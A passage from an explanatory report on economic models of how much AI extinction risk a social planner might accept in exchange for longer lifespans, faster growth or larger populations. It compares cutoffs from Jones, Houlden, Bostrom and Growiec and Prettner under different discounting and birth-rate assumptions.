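Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, because food and shelter matter as much in the second year as in the first. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as "in the same units". If the yearly risk of extinction is δ and the ordinary death rate is m, a person's chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ+m)T), which depends only on the sum of the two rates. An AI that raised the yearly extinction risk by 0.5 percentage points and lowered the ordinary death rate by the same amount would leave everyone's life expectancy unchanged.

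Jones considers an AI that halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The effective discount rate (r) includes the death rate, so it falls from 2% to 1.5%. If consumption never grew, welfare would rise from 6 / 0.02 = 300 to 6 / 0.015 = 400, and the cutoff would be

δ* = 1 − 300 / 400 = 25%.

The 6 cancels, so this result is the same for every γ and every value of a year of life. Ordinary growth of 2% changes it only slightly. At γ = 2, welfare with longer lives is 7 / 0.015 − 1 / 0.035 = 438, compared with 325 without them, which gives a cutoff of 26%. (Unless a sentence names another source, the calculations in this section are this report's own and use the baseline calibration.)

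The next table compares this with cases in which AI also makes people richer. The figures for both benefits together at γ = 2 and γ = 3 come from Jones.

| Benefit of a successful AI | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth only | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Halved death rate only | 28% | 26% | 25% |
| Halved death rate and 10% growth | 59% | 29% | 27% |
| Halved death rate and a singularity | Any risk short of certainty | 30% | 27% |

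When utility is already close to its upper bound, the choice of growth model hardly changes the acceptable extinction risk once lifespans double. At γ = 2, going from no extra growth to infinite consumption raises that risk cutoff by less than five percentage points. With log utility, growth still matters a great deal.

Much smaller medical gains can also be worth more than growth. At γ = 2, 10 more years of life expectancy are worth about as much as permanent 10% growth, and 16 more years about as much as an immediate singularity.

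Jones assumes that the death rate halves on the day of adoption. If it halved 25 years later, the extinction-risk cutoff for longer lives alone would fall from 26% to 18%. Medicine might also improve without the dangerous AI. If the death rate fell to 0.75% anyway, the cutoff for 10% growth and a 0.5% death rate would be 18% instead of 29%.

### Longer lives and a patient planner

When γ is 2 or 3, a more patient planner accepts less extinction risk for a singularity that doesn't lengthen lives, but more for one that does. When Jones lowers ρ − b, the planner's discount rate minus the birth rate, from 1% to −0.45%, the highest acceptable risk for a singularity that also halves the death rate rises from 30% to 91% at γ = 2 and from 27% to 91% at γ = 3.

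The reason is that halving the death rate takes the same half a percentage point off a much smaller discount rate. Adding the death rate to ρ − b, which is −0.45%, gives an effective rate of 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. An endless future at the utility ceiling is worth 7 / 0.0055 = 1,273 at the first rate and 7 / 0.0005 = 14,000 at the second. The lower discount rate alone makes the planner value the future with AI 11 times as highly. If ρ − b were −0.5%, the rate with AI would be zero, welfare would be infinite, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

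These cutoffs depend on an assumption about births. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Suppose the birth rate is 1%, which keeps the population stable without AI. If AI lowers the death rate to 0.5%, the population grows by 0.5% a year and is 148 times as large after a thousand years. Much of the benefit therefore comes from additional people.

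Jones argues that permanent population growth is not essential. If the same number of people are born every year, doubling their lifespans eventually doubles the population, which then stops growing. Without discounting, a utilitarian would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% to achieve this.

That is still a very high risk, but no amount of patience can raise the acceptable risk above it. The next table applies both assumptions about births to an AI that halves the death rate and brings a singularity, with γ = 2 and an initial birth rate of 1%.

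| Effective discount rate without AI | Cutoff with a constant birth rate | Cutoff with a constant number of births |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 23% |
| 1% | 52% | 29% |
| 0.55% | 91% | 34% |
| 0.5% | Any risk short of certainty | 35% |
| Approaching zero | Any risk short of certainty | 50% |

The 91% result falls to 34% when the number of births is held constant. Longer lives still justify much more risk than higher consumption does, but the most extreme cutoffs come from endless population growth.

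A third possibility is that people who live to 200 have children less often, in which case the birth rate might fall as far as the death rate. The population would then stay the same size, with fewer people over time, each living longer. Jones's planner adds up years of life regardless of who lives them, so two lives of 100 years count the same as one of 200. Halving the death rate would then add nothing to welfare, and the cutoff for 10% growth would be 4.9% again.

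This seems too harsh, because most people would rather live for 200 years than be replaced after 100. A planner can respect that preference by valuing whole lives. Houlden describes a later version of Jones's model that does this, using one discount rate for people's own futures and another for later generations. In an example with a singularity, where life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years and people discount their own futures at 1%, the cutoff for extinction risk is 25%.

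If consumption is constant and the same number of people are born with or without AI, the cutoff in such a model is

δ* = 1 − (own discount rate + new death rate) / (own discount rate + old death rate).

The acceptable extinction risk depends on how much people discount their own futures. The planner's discount rate for later generations does not affect it, because every generation gains in the same proportion. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% justifies a 50% risk if people do not discount their own futures at all, 25% if they discount them at 1%, and 8% if they discount them at 5%. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults' average discount rate was about 33% a year, which would lower the acceptable risk to 1.5%. Few economists would use such a high rate for a decision about the survival of humanity, and macroeconomic models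 typically use about 5%.

### More people as a benefit

AI might also increase the population directly. Houlden mentions better medicine, settlements on other planets and digital minds as possible ways, and adds population growth to Jones's first model, where the planner chooses how many years to use AI. If each year of use increases the population by a proportion n, expected welfare is proportional to

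e^(−δT) × e^(nT) × u(c).

The first two terms combine into e^(−(δ−n)T), so population growth offsets extinction risk point for point. The planner now stops when

v(c) = g / (δ − n).

With growth of 10% and a yearly extinction risk of 2%, the planner in Jones's original model never starts using AI. If AI also adds 1% a year to the population, the right-hand side rises from 5 to 0.10 / 0.01 = 10. With log utility, the planner then uses AI for 40 years and accepts a total extinction risk of 55%. With γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 9%.

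If n is at least as large as δ, another year of use is always worthwhile, and the planner never stops. Houlden compares this to a well-known problem with maximising expected value. A planner who does this should accept a gamble with a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of slightly more than doubling total welfare, and then accept it again. After ten such gambles, the chance that humanity has survived is less than one in a thousand.

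*Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* objects that an AI able to double lifespans would surely affect birth rates too, so it replaces Jones's death rate with the population growth rate. In its example, AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The cutoff for acceptable extinction risk is 52% if the planner counts every additional person equally. It falls to 36% if the value of a population rises only with the logarithm of its size, and to 8% with a more sharply curved function.

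The 36% figure is unreliable. To simplify the algebra, the post sets today's population to 1, on the grounds that the starting point of a utility scale is arbitrary. But the logarithm of 1 is zero, which is also the value assigned to extinction, so the calculation gives today's 8 billion people no value until the population grows. Using the actual population, with γ = 2, a singularity and a planner's discount rate of 2%, lowers the cutoff to about 9%, compared with 7% for the singularity alone. Additional people therefore raise the cutoff only a little when each adds less value than the last and the present population is already large.

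Average utilitarianism values how well people live at each time, not how many people there are. Growiec and Prettner show that births and ordinary deaths therefore don't affect how an average utilitarian planner discounts the future. Adopting this view in Jones's model would remove the whole gain from lower mortality, even if the population grew.

### Longer lives for people now alive

A different way to set aside additional people is to count only those who already exist. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence takes this approach, and its simplest model reaches much higher cutoffs than Jones's. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. Launching it raises expected lifespan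 if the chance that it kills everyone is below

1 − 40 / 1,400 = 97%.

Even if AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would put the acceptable extinction risk at 1 − 40 / 60 = 33%. Bostrom compares the decision to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

The 97% figure comes from valuing a year of life in the distant future the same as next year. In later models, Bostrom discounts future years at 3% a year. Applying that rate to the simple choice lowers the cutoff from 97% to 44%, because the discounted value of a remaining life rises only from 18 years to 33.

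Years of life may also have diminishing returns, though much weaker ones than consumption. As Bostrom notes, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Health economists have estimated that the value of a lifespan is proportional to its length raised to a power of about 0.65 to 0.85. With Bostrom's middle value of 0.74, a doubled lifespan is worth 1.67 times as much as the original, which justifies a risk of death of up to 40%, less than the coin flip's 50%. The same adjustment lowers the 44% cutoff to 35%.

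Another possibility is that life beyond about 70 adds little value, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. He thinks this confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it, and cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value being alive, but it doesn't tell us how much a person's thousandth year would be worth.

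People of different ages would also disagree. If AI gave everyone 20 more years, someone with 10 years left would gain from accepting any risk below 67%, while someone with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25%. Bostrom adds that many old people might prefer to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, but that young people also want to keep their parents and grandparents alive.

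In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls the paper's support for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In an online discussion, critics objected that people also care about their children and about the world not ending. Bostrom replied that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people's interests, but that this could be one part of a more plausible view.

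Leaving future people out of Jones's model removes the benefit of a growing population, but it also removes the loss of the generations that extinction would prevent from being born. At γ = 2, if people discount their own futures at 2%, a planner who counted only existing people would accept a 22% risk of extinction for 10% growth and a halved death rate, less than the 29% in Jones's version. Bostrom's cutoffs are higher mainly because he assumes much longer lives and, in the simplest model, no discounting.

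A high cutoff also doesn't justify neglecting safety, because people who would accept a large risk to live much longer would still pay a great deal to reduce that risk. Jones calculates that the value of life used in US policy implies that people would be willing to pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

### Is extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths?

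The planner's indifference between a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of the population depends partly on a constant birth rate, which leaves the population a tenth smaller for ever after those deaths. If the number of births stays the same instead, the population recovers. With a 2% discount rate, a 1% death rate and constant consumption, a 10% chance of extinction is then 1.5 times as bad as losing 10% of the population. At a discount rate of 0.1%, it is 11 times as bad, because most of the value lies in future generations that extinction would prevent but losing 10% of the population would not.

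Growiec and Prettner analyse this difference by asking how each kind of risk affects people's willingness to wait. Someone who cares only about their own life discounts the future equally for both risks, since either could kill them before they enjoy it. If births keep the population stable, someone who cares equally about all their descendants discounts the future only for the risk of extinction. They also consider a gene's perspective, from which births only partly offset deaths because a child inherits half of each parent's genes.

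Their result suggests another benefit of AI that does not come through consumption. If AI helped to prevent wars or engineered pandemics, it could lower the risk of extinction from other causes, which new births could not do. Take a planner with γ = 2 who discounts the future only because of a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. An AI that permanently halved that risk would double humanity's expected future from 1,000 to 2,000 years, and the planner would accept a 50% risk of extinction at adoption in exchange. An AI that doubled the yearly risk would halve the expected future and would not be worth adopting even if it made consumption infinite.

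Growiec and Prettner also point out that people who come to believe extinction is likely have a reason to care less about the distant future, which weakens their incentive to invest in preventing extinction. The exception is when they believe a particular measure would work, because they would then expect a longer future.

None of this accounts for the view that extinction is bad in itself, beyond the lives it ends or prevents, perhaps because it would end human history and culture. A planner could include this by giving extinction a negative value instead of zero. At γ = 2, an AI that brings 10% growth and halves the death rate justifies an extinction risk of up to 29% in Jones's model. If the loss from extinction were twice as large as Jones assumes, the cutoff would be 17%. If it were eight times as large, the cutoff would be 4.9%, the same as Jones's figure for 10% growth without longer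 lives.
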